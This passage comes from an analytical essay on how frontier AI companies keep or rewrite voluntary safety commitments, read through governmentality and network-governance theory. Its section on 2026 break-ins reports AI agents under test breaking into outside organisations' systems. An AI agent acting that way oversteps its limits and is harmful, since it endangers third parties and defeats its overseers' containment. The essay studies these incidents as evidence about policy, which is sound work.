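Wang and colleagues count a lack of public disclosure as failure, although only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A zero on any other commitment may mean that a company did nothing or that it kept its work private. Secrecy is easiest to defend in security, and Wang and colleagues concede that full openness about how weights are protected could weaken the protection. They reply that at least one company met every indicator, so the others could probably disclose more. That is a fair argument for more disclosure, but Meta's score of zero still doesn't show how well it protects its weights.

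A company that publishes nothing has failed to meet the public reporting commitment. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five published evaluations of severe risks such as help with making biological weapons. This is probably the study's best evidence of an unkept promise, although the companies had agreed to publish dangerous-capability results only where it was responsible to do so, and only for models above a certain level of power.

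The study provides very little evidence on whether signing changed companies' behavior, because it covers only signatories and scores each of them once. It cannot show whether they behaved better than other companies or than they had before signing. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's business practices. If so, the early signatories may largely have promised to do what they were already doing.

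A better study would score companies at several dates before and after they signed and compare them with similar companies that never signed, as researchers have done for voluntary programmes in other industries. Because companies signed at different times, later signers could also serve as a comparison for earlier ones until they signed themselves. Some of the bias would remain, however, because companies chose when to sign.

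Asking the companies directly does not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues recount that MIT Technology Review did so a year after the first companies signed, and six of the first seven signatories replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting. These findings broadly match the later scores, but both assessments relied on what companies chose to say about themselves.

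### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early version counted 11, with xAI's still marked as a draft and Nvidia's missing. By December 2025, METR had added Nvidia's, which brought the total to 12 of 20 companies.

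Ten months after the deadline, six companies had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR lists two more as partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices. Ten of the 16 original signatories had published a framework.

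*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that the total was still 12 in March 2026. Evidence collected up to June 2026 for an independent scorecard shows no framework from Mistral or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

So most signatories kept this promise, including the best-known American developers. It is less clear how many frameworks exist because of the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its own in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. The summit is a more plausible cause for companies that had no framework beforehand, since they faced a public deadline that others were meeting. After 2025 the causes are harder to separate, because California, New York and the European Union began to require such documents by law.

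### The scorecards of 2026

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three companies' scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where 4 is an A.

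For the White House scores, Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had documented what they promised, whereas the panel graded safety practices against its own view of what would be good enough. A company could therefore keep every promise and still get a poor grade, if it had promised little. The panel graded safety frameworks separately, from B- to F, and found that even the fuller ones sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

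Readers have reasons to treat the grades cautiously. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Each reviewer chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights openly, because customers can add their own safety controls.

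A company's grade also depends on how much it discloses. Four of the nine companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the institute's survey, and all three companies that failed were among them. Those three may have poor safety practices, but they also gave the reviewers less to credit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead both scorings, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because both scorings relied heavily on public documents and these companies publish a lot of them.

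The panel reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. A score that compares a company's conduct only with the current text of its pledges would miss these changes.

### When a company rewrites its promise

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the clearest case. The original version required Anthropic to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft if a model became able to, for instance, help someone make biological weapons. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in PC Gamer.

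Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund identify other cuts:

- Anthropic no longer promises to protect its weights against theft by states. That standard is now a recommendation for the whole industry.
- Anthropic had promised a written case for safety once a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. The new threshold is much higher, at a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, and the written case is also now only a recommendation.
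- The policy specifies safeguards for only the next level of capability, where it had previously looked two levels ahead.

Anthropic kept the safeguards already in force. It added a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and promised reports every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. It will try to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

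Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and no company could implement some of the most demanding security measures alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's main argument was that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also worried that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

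Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people believed. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second widened this exception to include cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had let people think the pause was binding.

Critics were not persuaded by these reasons. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises by any AI company worthless. The Future of Life Institute's panel accused the four developers of changing their standards after setting them. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, warning that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that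 rivals might weaken their own pledges without adding any transparency. They later concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it would not keep, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

If their defence is right and informed observers never expected Anthropic to pause, dropping the pledge may have changed the company's future conduct very little, but the original pledge had also protected the public less than it appeared to. A promise to pause matters mainly when a company has much to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation was drawing nearer.

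It is debatable whether the rewrite also broke the Seoul commitments. Under the Seoul text, companies that change their approach should publish their reasons, and Anthropic did. But a framework without a promise to pause does not seem to carry out the Seoul promise to hold back a model if safeguards cannot reduce its risks to a tolerable level.

Checks for breach therefore cannot catch a company that always changes its policy before the policy becomes inconvenient, because that company will have a perfect record of compliance. Anthropic introduced three further versions of its policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026, so an outsider judging a particular model would first have to decide which version applied. Outsiders could judge each model against the policy in force when its training began. Revision is sometimes justified, since a company should be able to correct a threshold that turns out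 to measure the wrong thing.

The old policy may also have done some good. Anthropic says it pushed the company to develop classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The company activated the wider set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic's account is unusually specific evidence that a voluntary policy changed conduct, but Anthropic wrote the policy and had other reasons to stop customers from using its product to make weapons.

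### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. (An agent is a model that can take actions by itself, such as running programs.) The incidents do not prove that the companies broke their promises to test their models responsibly.

Break-ins by agents during tests show that the companies were testing for dangerous cyber abilities, as the White House commitments of 2023 required, and that the tests found them. Those commitments listed dangers to look for but did not require companies to isolate the tests from the outside world. The Accord does address isolation, but the companies signed it only in September.

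The incidents are much stronger evidence about effectiveness. The tests exposed outsiders to danger, although people usually think of testing as a way to find a danger before it reaches the public. A company that ran more tests to keep its promise could even have increased the risk if it did not also isolate its test systems better. A promise to test is therefore incomplete unless it also covers how the tests will be contained.

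Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the incidents alone, because that would require the number of similar tests that ended safely. The incidents also do not show that OpenAI and Anthropic are less careful than companies that have reported nothing. Some victims never noticed, so a developer with poor monitoring might have had similar incidents without anyone finding out. The Future of Life Institute's grades do not help compare the companies' care, because the institute stopped collecting evidence before the incidents were disclosed.

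To decide whether a company had been careless, an investigator would need to know what isolation it had planned, whether staff had set it up correctly, and how quickly they noticed that the isolation had failed. A plan that was inadequate from the start points to a weak policy. If the plan was good but staff did not follow it, the company's practice did not match its policy.

### Policies that stay on paper

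Sociologists call a lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice "decoupling". John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt policies, offices and job titles partly because outsiders expect them, and that these make an organisation look legitimate even if they do little for its work. Where the formal rules would get in the way of the work, managers let it go on separately and avoid close inspection that would expose the gap.

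Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. A policy team may sincerely believe in the safety framework it has written, while engineers work to a launch date and seldom think about it. AI companies seem prone to decoupling because promises to governments bring them public credit, outsiders rarely inspect their work, and they face strong pressure to release models.

In one case, the Future of Life Institute's panel rated Meta's written whistleblower policy as reasonable but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. The panel's complaint about xAI concerns the policy itself, in which it found no procedure linking a breached danger threshold to the decision to release a model. xAI could follow such a policy perfectly without ever withholding a model.

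Published documents can reveal a weak policy, but evidence of decoupling has to come mostly from inside the company. Several kinds of record would be useful:

- Dates would show whether the testers had finished before executives decided on a release, and whether testing became shorter when a rival was about to launch.
- Access logs would show how many people could copy the model weights, which an investigator could compare with the number whose jobs required it.
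- Records of exceptions would show how often executives overruled the safety staff.
- Confidential interviews would show whether engineers and safety staff described the same process.

The best evidence against decoupling would be a decision that went against the company's commercial interests, such as delaying a launch or removing a feature after a bad test result. If a company has never changed a release because of its framework, its models may never have required a change, but outsiders should be suspicious. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report possible violations anonymously, and a third party reviews each year whether the company has met its main procedural commitments. The review could detect decoupling if the reviewer examines logs and decisions as well as the documents that describe them.

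A company might follow its policy exactly and still not reduce the danger much. Anthropic's models, for example, now pass most of the quick tests for biological risk, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. Passing does not show that the risk is high either, so Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer in this position can keep its promise to test without being able to tell a government how dangerous its newest model is.

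## Governmentality and the self-governing company

A company that writes a safety framework also runs the tests, interprets the results and can change the text. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments nonetheless asked developers for these frameworks and left the contents largely to them. In light of the French philosopher Michel Foucault's work, this can be seen as a way of governing rather than a decision to give it up. In lectures in the late 1970s, Foucault studied how authorities rule by shaping how people govern themselves, and he called this way of thinking and acting governmentality.

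### The conduct of conduct

A government that wants households to use less electricity could ration the supply, or it could have every bill show the household's consumption next to that of similar homes. Without being ordered to use less, some families will then start to watch the figure and feel that they ought to bring it down. Scholars call this the "conduct of conduct", where the first "conduct" means leading people and the second means how they behave. In Donzelot and Gordon's *Governing Liberal Societies* (2008), a published conversation, Jacques Donzelot explains the idea as working through people's autonomy instead of through coercion.

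Foucault's 1977–78 lectures, *Security, Territory, Population*, begin by comparing three ways of dealing with theft. A legal code forbids theft and fixes a penalty. Discipline adds surveillance of likely thieves, and work and training in prison to reform those who are caught. Under what Foucault called an apparatus of security, those governing ask how much theft there usually is, what it would cost to reduce it further, and what level society can accept. He made the same comparison for disease. Medieval towns expelled lepers, authorities facing plague confined people to their houses and inspected them, and eighteenth-century doctors compared death rates to decide whether inoculation against smallpox was worth its risks.

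Foucault described sovereignty (rule by command and prohibition), discipline and government as a triangle, with all three present at once rather than newer forms of power replacing older ones. He also remarked that political thought had yet to cut off the king's head. Jonathan Joseph, a political theorist, warns against the common misreading that this remark rejects all talk of sovereignty.

All three forms of power could operate in one AI company. An export order that bars foreigners from using a model is a sovereign command. Access logs and checks on the staff who handle model weights are discipline. A safety framework looks more like government in Foucault's narrower sense, because it is mostly about how much risk is tolerable and which safeguards would keep risk below that level.

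### Miller and Rose's vocabulary

The sociologists Peter Miller and Nikolas Rose turned these ideas into a method in articles from 1990 and 1992. Their terms are abstract, so it helps to start with an example in which officials want fewer people to get food poisoning in restaurants.

- A political rationality is a shared way of thinking about who should govern what. Here it might be the belief that the state should protect diners but should not run restaurants.
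- A programme is a plan for dealing with a particular problem, such as rating every restaurant for hygiene.
- Technologies of government are the practical devices that put a programme into effect: the inspector's checklist, the score out of five, the sticker on the door.
- Translation happens when one party's aim takes a form that another party can adopt for its own reasons. The official wants fewer infections and the owner wants more customers, but once diners look for the sticker, both want a five.
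- Action at a distance is what officials achieve if all this works. A ministry in the capital affects how a cook 300 miles away stores raw chicken, though on most days no official is in the kitchen.

Rose and Miller (1992), in *Political Power beyond the State*, add that every political rationality has a moral side, since it assigns duties to different authorities. It also has its own vocabulary and a picture of what is to be governed, such as a population or an economy. Jessop describes analysing power in terms of rationalities, programmes and technologies as typical of an "Anglo-Foucauldian" school.

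Action at a distance especially suits liberal governments, because they depend heavily on what families and firms do but recognise them as a private sphere they are not supposed to run. According to Rose and Miller, experts connect government to this sphere. An accountant or a doctor can turn a political worry about productivity or public health into advice that a manager or a parent wants to follow.

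Experts can also obstruct government. Rose and Miller's main example is the British National Health Service. In the 1950s the Ministry of Health lacked even basic information about how many doctors there were and where they worked. It made policy largely by sending out about 120 circulars a year, which hospitals could ignore. The doctors had created what Rose and Miller call an enclosure, an area in which outsiders cannot easily challenge the experts' judgement. Officials tried to open it up with figures on hospital efficiency, and spending on efficiency studies rose from £18,000 in 1963–64 to £250,000 in 1966–67, but the enclosure held until the 1970s. A ministry dealing with a frontier developer is in a similar position, except that the experts work for a commercial company.

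In *Governing the Present* (2008), Miller and Rose recall moving from "why" questions to "how" questions. Instead of explaining why an institution appeared, they trace the devices and encounters through which people govern. They also decline to look behind what people said for their real motives or interests. So even a good description of a safety framework in these terms would not show that the framework had caused anything.

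### Taking on responsibility, and making it checkable

Responsibilisation occurs when a private party comes to treat a public problem as its own duty to manage. For example, police who are short of money may urge shopkeepers to fit alarms and join a neighbourhood watch. Burglary used to be a matter for the police, but now a shopkeeper who is burgled without an alarm may feel that she was careless, and her insurer may agree. Garland's *'Governmentality' and the Problem of Crime* (2003), first published in 1997, draws on a similar idea, the criminologist Pat O'Malley's "responsible individual", to help explain the growing demand for private security.

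The sociologist Ronen Shamir applied responsibilisation to companies in 2008. He argued that as governments adopt the methods of the market, people increasingly expect businesses to act as moral agents. A company in that role has to work out for itself what could go wrong, which is more demanding than knowing and obeying the rules.

A companion article by Shamir, *Corporate Social Responsibility*, discusses the Equator Principles, a scheme in which banks oversee the social and environmental performance of projects they finance. A bank considering a loan for a dam might ask what will happen to the villagers upstream, a question that a ministry would once have handled. *Responsibilization of Business and the Informational Ethics of ESG* (2025) makes a similar connection for environmental, social and governance standards. Shamir thought that such moral duties help sustain government through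 markets. An AI developer that accepts responsibility for a catastrophic risk also strengthens its claim to be the right party to manage it.

Responsibility is hard to inspect. A hospital inspector, for example, cannot watch every nurse wash her hands, so the hospital keeps a hygiene log and the inspector checks that. Michael Power, who studies accounting, argued in 1997 that modern auditors typically examine an organisation's own controls more than the work itself, and that the organisation must first make itself auditable by producing suitable records. Power feared that these records might stop matching the work, the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan had described. He also feared what he called colonisation, the opposite problem, where the audit takes over the work and the nurse spends more time on the log than with her patients.

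The White House Accord of 2026 closely fits Power's account, because the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls operate as the company intends. Colonisation could occur here too, since safety researchers who expect an audit may concentrate on dangers that are easy to score and neglect those that call for judgement.

### One framework, step by step

No published study seems to apply governmentality to frontier safety frameworks. The nearest is perhaps Samadi (2026), *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, an article on Samadi's own website that compares documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Samadi follows a concern about a capability through thresholds, evaluations, safeguards, internal review and selective disclosure until it appears in a public report. The following paragraphs apply Rose and Miller's terms to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the danger that a model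 could help someone make a biological weapon. This application is new, and nobody has tested it against records from inside a company.

Anthropic first has to single out this danger from everything a powerful model might do. Rose and Miller stress that programmes of government start from problems that somebody has defined, and much depends on which problems are defined. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, scored governance documents on how well they address different risks. Anthropic's policy received 0.3 for economic and systemic risks, and Google DeepMind's framework received 0.0. For security and conflict, OpenAI's framework scored 2.0 and the EU's AI Act 0.5. These scores are rough evidence, but the pattern is plausible. If a company does not name mass unemployment as a danger, it will have no test, threshold or responsible manager for it. Leslie,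 Ashurst and colleagues similarly complain that debates about testing models at the early frontier AI summits drew attention from the deeper question of who sets the agenda.

The company must then make the danger measurable. To measure how much a model helps with a biological weapon, testers might give two groups of novices the same laboratory task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. The difference is called uplift. Rose and Miller similarly argue that officials could try to manage the economy only after economists had marked out certain processes as economic and described how they worked. Rose, in *Governing by Numbers*, calls numbers "relays" that promise to align public authority with the values of citizens. An uplift score can also connect people, by letting a biologist, an executive and a minister discuss one figure even if each has a different idea of what is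 dangerous. But the figure is only as useful as the test, as Anthropic found when its models began to pass most of the quick biological tests.

A score starts to guide decisions once the company ties it to a threshold, as Anthropic did when it required stricter safeguards for models that could help with biological weapons. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* finds the same structure of tiered thresholds and matching safeguards in the frameworks of OpenAI, Google and xAI. Miller and Rose noticed something similar in factory cost accounting and mental testing, which both compare individuals with a norm. Managers can use a norm to influence people "without telling people daily how to live their lives". Likewise, an engineer who sees a model approaching a threshold may start work on safeguards before anyone tells her to.

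Outsiders also have the most reason to be suspicious of the threshold. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Digital fairness, AI self-regulation and the limits of voluntary safety framework* objects that companies control the definitions and benchmarks, so nobody outside can tell whether safety has improved or the company has only changed how it is defined or measured.

Anthropic has made an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for overseeing the policy, and its board has a role in approving changes. Responsibilisation now reaches individuals. An engineer who once regarded a risk as society's problem must now finish a classifier for it by a certain date. Miller and Rose would study the norms by which she and her colleagues judge her work, rather than her private feelings about this responsibility.

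Finally, Anthropic reports outward, through its regular risk reports. Rose and Miller borrow the sociologist Bruno Latour's term "centre of calculation" for a place where people collect records from many sites to compare them and plan. Their example is France under Louis XIV, whose minister Colbert regulated how merchants kept their accounts and had local administrators send detailed information to the capital. With safety frameworks, the company keeps the fullest records and officials see a selection. The centre of calculation may therefore be the company's own safety team, which complicates the view that the framework is an instrument of the state.

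### What to expect if the reading is right

Since Rose and Miller avoid causal claims, anyone who wants predictions has to derive them. If safety frameworks really let governments act at a distance, one would expect to see the following:

- Staff use the thresholds in ordinary decisions, even when no outsider would ever find out.
- When officials start to worry about a new danger, companies develop tests and thresholds for it without an order.
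- Officials ask about scores and controls more often than they give instructions about particular models.
- After a failure, companies and officials repair the measures and keep the general approach.

The last expectation has some weak support. After the break-ins of summer 2026, the Accord called for controls against hacking, but almost any response short of a ban would have fitted the expectation too.

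Staff behaviour when nobody is watching would be much stronger evidence. The governmentality reading would be weaker if engineers could not say which threshold applied to the model they were about to release, or if testing became shorter whenever the results would stay private. A natural experiment could test the second expectation. Suppose several governments spent a year urging developers to treat mass unemployment as a severe risk, without threatening legislation. If no company created a measure for it, action at a distance would have failed for that aim. If companies only ever adopted aims they already had, it would be misleading to say that governments were steering them.

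### The argument in five premises

The claim that governments govern frontier developers through the companies' own self-government rests on five premises:

1. Governments want to limit the dangers of frontier models but know too little to prescribe the limits in detail.
2. For that reason, they have encouraged developers to create systems for governing themselves.
3. These systems turn public aims into aims that companies pursue as their own.
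4. Company staff make different decisions because of the systems.
5. Governments can influence what the systems aim at, or how strict they are, without giving orders.

The first premise is mostly true, since officials have limited expertise and legislation is slow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that governance should aim only for "a modicum of order", and that the state will struggle to see what smaller developers are doing. But OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists things that the US government has and no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence. Officials may know more than Anthropic about which kinds of help a weapons programme needs, even if they know less about how a model works.

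The evidence for the second premise varies by company. Anthropic's original policy came before the Seoul commitments, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the first companies as publishing theirs voluntarily. Governments may have prompted later companies to publish policies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) groups these policies with the White House and Seoul commitments as the companies' "own self-governance mechanisms", but does not specify who encouraged whom. Governments also had reasons other than ignorance to prefer that companies govern themselves, including competition with rival states.

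The third premise is hard to assess where public and private aims already coincide. No developer wants its product to help with a biological attack, so a company may need no translation to adopt the aim of preventing one. Aims that burden companies make a better test. Governments want to keep model weights away from hostile states. That aim entered Anthropic's framework, but the company stopped promising to meet it once it judged that it could not do so alone.

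The classifiers that Anthropic attributes to its policy are the best evidence for the fourth premise. Without internal records, nobody can tell how often a threshold has led to a change that commercial or legal concerns would not have caused anyway.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy is useful evidence on the fifth premise, because the company explained it partly by Washington's turn towards competitiveness. If that explanation is right, a change in the government's priorities helped to change a company's rules for itself without any official ordering it. This is close to what Rose and Miller mean by action at a distance, although here it loosened the rules. People who hope that self-government will bring public aims into companies should expect those aims to be those of whichever administration is in office.

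The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one usually drawn from it. Governments have helped spread a form of self-government among developers, and government priorities probably affect its content. But there is little evidence yet that governments can make it stricter when that would be expensive for developers.

### Objections

Critics of governmentality have long complained that it neglects coercion and law. Garland's own field shows the problem, because governments that urged citizens to guard against crime were also sending more people to prison. Kerr objects in *Beheading the king and enthroning the market* that the approach rests on a "top-down" and dualist conception, which makes it less useful to anyone who wants to criticise or change society. Kerr's title suggests a further worry for AI, that the market may end up ruling once the analysis sets the sovereign aside.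 A description of governmental techniques could easily miss, for example, a developer loosening a threshold because a rival has released a better model.

*Governed By Law?* (Rose and Valverde 1998) begins its reply to the point about law with a passage in which Foucault denies that law is fading away and argues that it operates more and more as a norm. A statute that requires a developer to write and follow a safety framework would work like this, since it would make the company set standards and measure itself against them. Rose and Miller also treat legislation and public money as powerful resources for any government that wants to build a network around itself. The theory therefore has room for law, but it does not explain when officials will stop shaping conduct and start giving orders, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026.

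O'Malley, Lorna Weir and Clifford Shearing complained in 1997 that scholars of governmentality studied the plans of officials and experts but paid too little attention to the results, including how people resisted. The complaint applies to research on safety frameworks, because the frameworks are public but most decisions made under them are not. Rose and Miller had acknowledged that plans go wrong. They called government "a congenitally failing operation" and traced decades of frustrated reform in the health service, which they could do because historians had access to reports and budgets. Until researchers can see comparable records from AI companies, they will mostly be studying what the companies intend. O'Malley continued to support the approach, and *Governmentality* (Rose, O'Malley and Valverde, 2006) weighs the main criticisms of it and defends its continuing value.

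A theory in which government always partly fails may seem to fit every outcome. A promise that Anthropic keeps counts as successful self-government, and one that it rewrites counts as the expected failure followed by another attempt to do better. Garland's partial defence is that the governmentality literature has no general thesis that researchers could simply "apply" to crime, only a set of objects to study and questions to ask. A vocabulary of this kind cannot be false, but researchers also cannot use it to explain why one developer's framework is stricter than another's, and they should not write as if they could. The specific claims they make with it, such as the fifth premise, can still be wrong.

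The most important objection for frontier AI is that the companies acted before the state did. In Rose and Miller's account of Colbert, the state designed the system and merchants learned to keep the books, whereas AI companies wrote the measures that governments later borrowed. According to Model Republic, early laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act built their requirements on the companies' evaluations and frameworks. OpenAI itself then proposed the next stage, in a blueprint that presents the White House commitments and testing by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as existing building blocks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the proposal appeared the day after Trump's June order on AI. The proposal would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, then stop the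 states from making their own.

Rose and Miller's theory can accommodate this order of events. They insist that "the State" did not inspire the programmes by which nineteenth-century lawyers, doctors and philanthropists set out to improve conduct. In the health service, they found that doctors had translated the interests of ministers into their own, so that influence ran from doctors to ministers. But the claim that governments steer companies through self-government now looks much weaker, because the developers may instead have taught governments which dangers to worry about and how to measure them. This would not necessarily be capture, since a measure can be good even if an interested party invented it. A researcher could investigate the direction of influence by looking for cases in which officials and a developer disagreed about a threshold, and checking whose definition was kept.

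It is also unclear whether the theory applies outside the "advanced liberal democracies" Rose and Miller wrote about, where officials have to respect the independence of private firms. Miller and Rose's *Poliittiset rationalisaatiot ja hallintatekniikat* (1989) described a political rationality that works by creating self-government and treats citizens as people who choose among marketed options. China's rulers do not share that view of citizens, yet 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments much like the Western ones.

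Techniques such as thresholds and red-teaming can perhaps spread without the liberal thinking that first accompanied them. Foucault's triangle allows for this, because a state can combine self-assessment with close command. The same document may then work differently in different places. A Chinese developer may test its models because officials expect it to, and an American one because its staff have come to see the tests as part of good engineering, or the reverse may be true. A researcher could learn more from what happens to a company that stops testing than from the wording of the commitments.

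## Government testing institutes and networks of evaluators

Outsiders can usually see a developer's internal records only if the company allows it. Since 2023, governments and nonprofits have built up organisations that negotiate this access. Their staff test models, often before release, and occasionally question the people who made them. In Britain and the United States, these organisations cannot order a developer to cooperate. Two theories describe such arrangements. In network governance, the state is one participant among several, while in orchestration it has a plan and leaves others to carry it out.

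### Steering without a commander

In *The New Governance* (1996), the political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes used the word "governance" for self-organising networks whose members depend on one another and deal with one another repeatedly, under rules they have negotiated and that work only as far as they trust each other. The state can steer such a network, but only indirectly and imperfectly. Suppose, for example, that an elderly patient is ready to leave a British hospital. The hospital needs the bed, the local council arranges care at home, a private firm supplies the carers and a charity provides transport. None of them can give orders to the rest, but each has something the others need, so they bargain week after week.

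Developers and evaluators depend on each other in a similar way in AI testing. The developer has the model, the logs and the staff, while the evaluator has skill in finding dangerous behaviour and a reputation for independence, which a company cannot produce for itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists building trust in the company's evaluations and safeguards as one reason for inviting outside experts. A government institute can add classified knowledge of what attackers are trying to do.

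Anne-Marie Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) describes government networks, in which bank supervisors, judges and other officials deal directly with their counterparts abroad instead of going through foreign ministries. She distinguishes these networks by whether their members exchange information, help one another enforce the law, or bring national rules and methods closer together.

Somebody still has to organise the meetings. Keith Provan and Patrick Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), identify three forms:

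- In a shared network the members run everything together. This suits a small group whose members trust one another and largely agree on their aims.
- In a network led by one member, that member takes the main decisions and coordinates the work. This can succeed even if the others hardly trust each other, as long as they trust the leader.
- In a network with a separate administrator, the members set up a body whose only job is to run the network. This suits larger groups with complicated joint work.

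### Four ways to get a model tested

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who had helped define legalization, later wrote *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015) with Philipp Genschel and Bernhard Zangl. Their scheme classifies governance by whether a governing body deals with its target directly or through somebody else, and by whether it firmly controls the party it deals with. The table applies the scheme to a government that wants a developer's new model tested for cyberattack skills.

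| | Firm control | No firm control |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Command: an agency orders the developer to run the test and can fine it for refusing | Collaboration: government scientists test the model with the developer, which is free to decline |
| **Through a third party** | Delegation: the government appoints a laboratory, instructs it and can dismiss it | Orchestration: officials find a nonprofit that already wants to run such tests and give it money, information or public backing |

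An orchestrating government can bring people together, suggest an agenda, give practical help, endorse good work and keep groups from duplicating each other's efforts. But it hasn't hired the nonprofits involved, so it can't dismiss them. Orchestration therefore works only if a nonprofit wants roughly what the government wants, and the nonprofit's freedom to leave limits what officials can demand.

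Abbott, Snidal and David Levi-Faur (2017) proposed a related model with three roles: a rule-maker, a target whose conduct the rule governs, and a regulatory intermediary that helps apply the rule. For example, a ministry might define organic farming and rely on a private certifier to inspect farms. The target can also influence the intermediary and the rule-maker. If the farmer chooses and pays the certifier, the certifier has a reason to be lenient, and the farmer and certifier may both lobby the ministry for a looser definition.

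### The organisations and their links

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was originally called the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST, the department's standards agency.

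Both belong to an international network that began in November 2024, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. At a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the members changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as Network Coordinator.

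In Slaughter's terms, this network exchanges information and tries to bring national methods together, but it does not enforce rules. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* states the founders' aim to align their technical work on research, testing and guidance, and to share results "as appropriate". As coordinator, Britain supports and helps guide joint work, so the network falls somewhere between Provan and Kenis's shared form and the form led by one member. China is not a member, so the network gives Western officials no regular way to compare their results with those of Chinese testers.

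Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded their own network, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. It most resembles a network with a separate administrator, since its staff coordinate research and information sharing for member companies. That makes it useful for agreeing on methods but badly placed to judge its members, because they fund and govern it.

The private evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, small organisations that study what models can do and how they misbehave. A CNBC report, reproduced by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), describes most such groups as nonprofits that received little attention until the autumn of 2026.

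### An access agreement, step by step

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024. These memoranda of understanding gave the US institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on risks. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the arrangements work.

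The Commerce Secretary has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. A standing agreement between CAISI and a company saves them from negotiating over every model. The company still knows about a new model first, and officials can hardly ask to test a model they have not heard of.

Developers often give testers versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to write malicious code, a tester learns that the refusal works but not how good the code would have been. Testing a version without safeguards shows what someone might be able to do by stealing the weights or bypassing the safeguards. Some tests can take place in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

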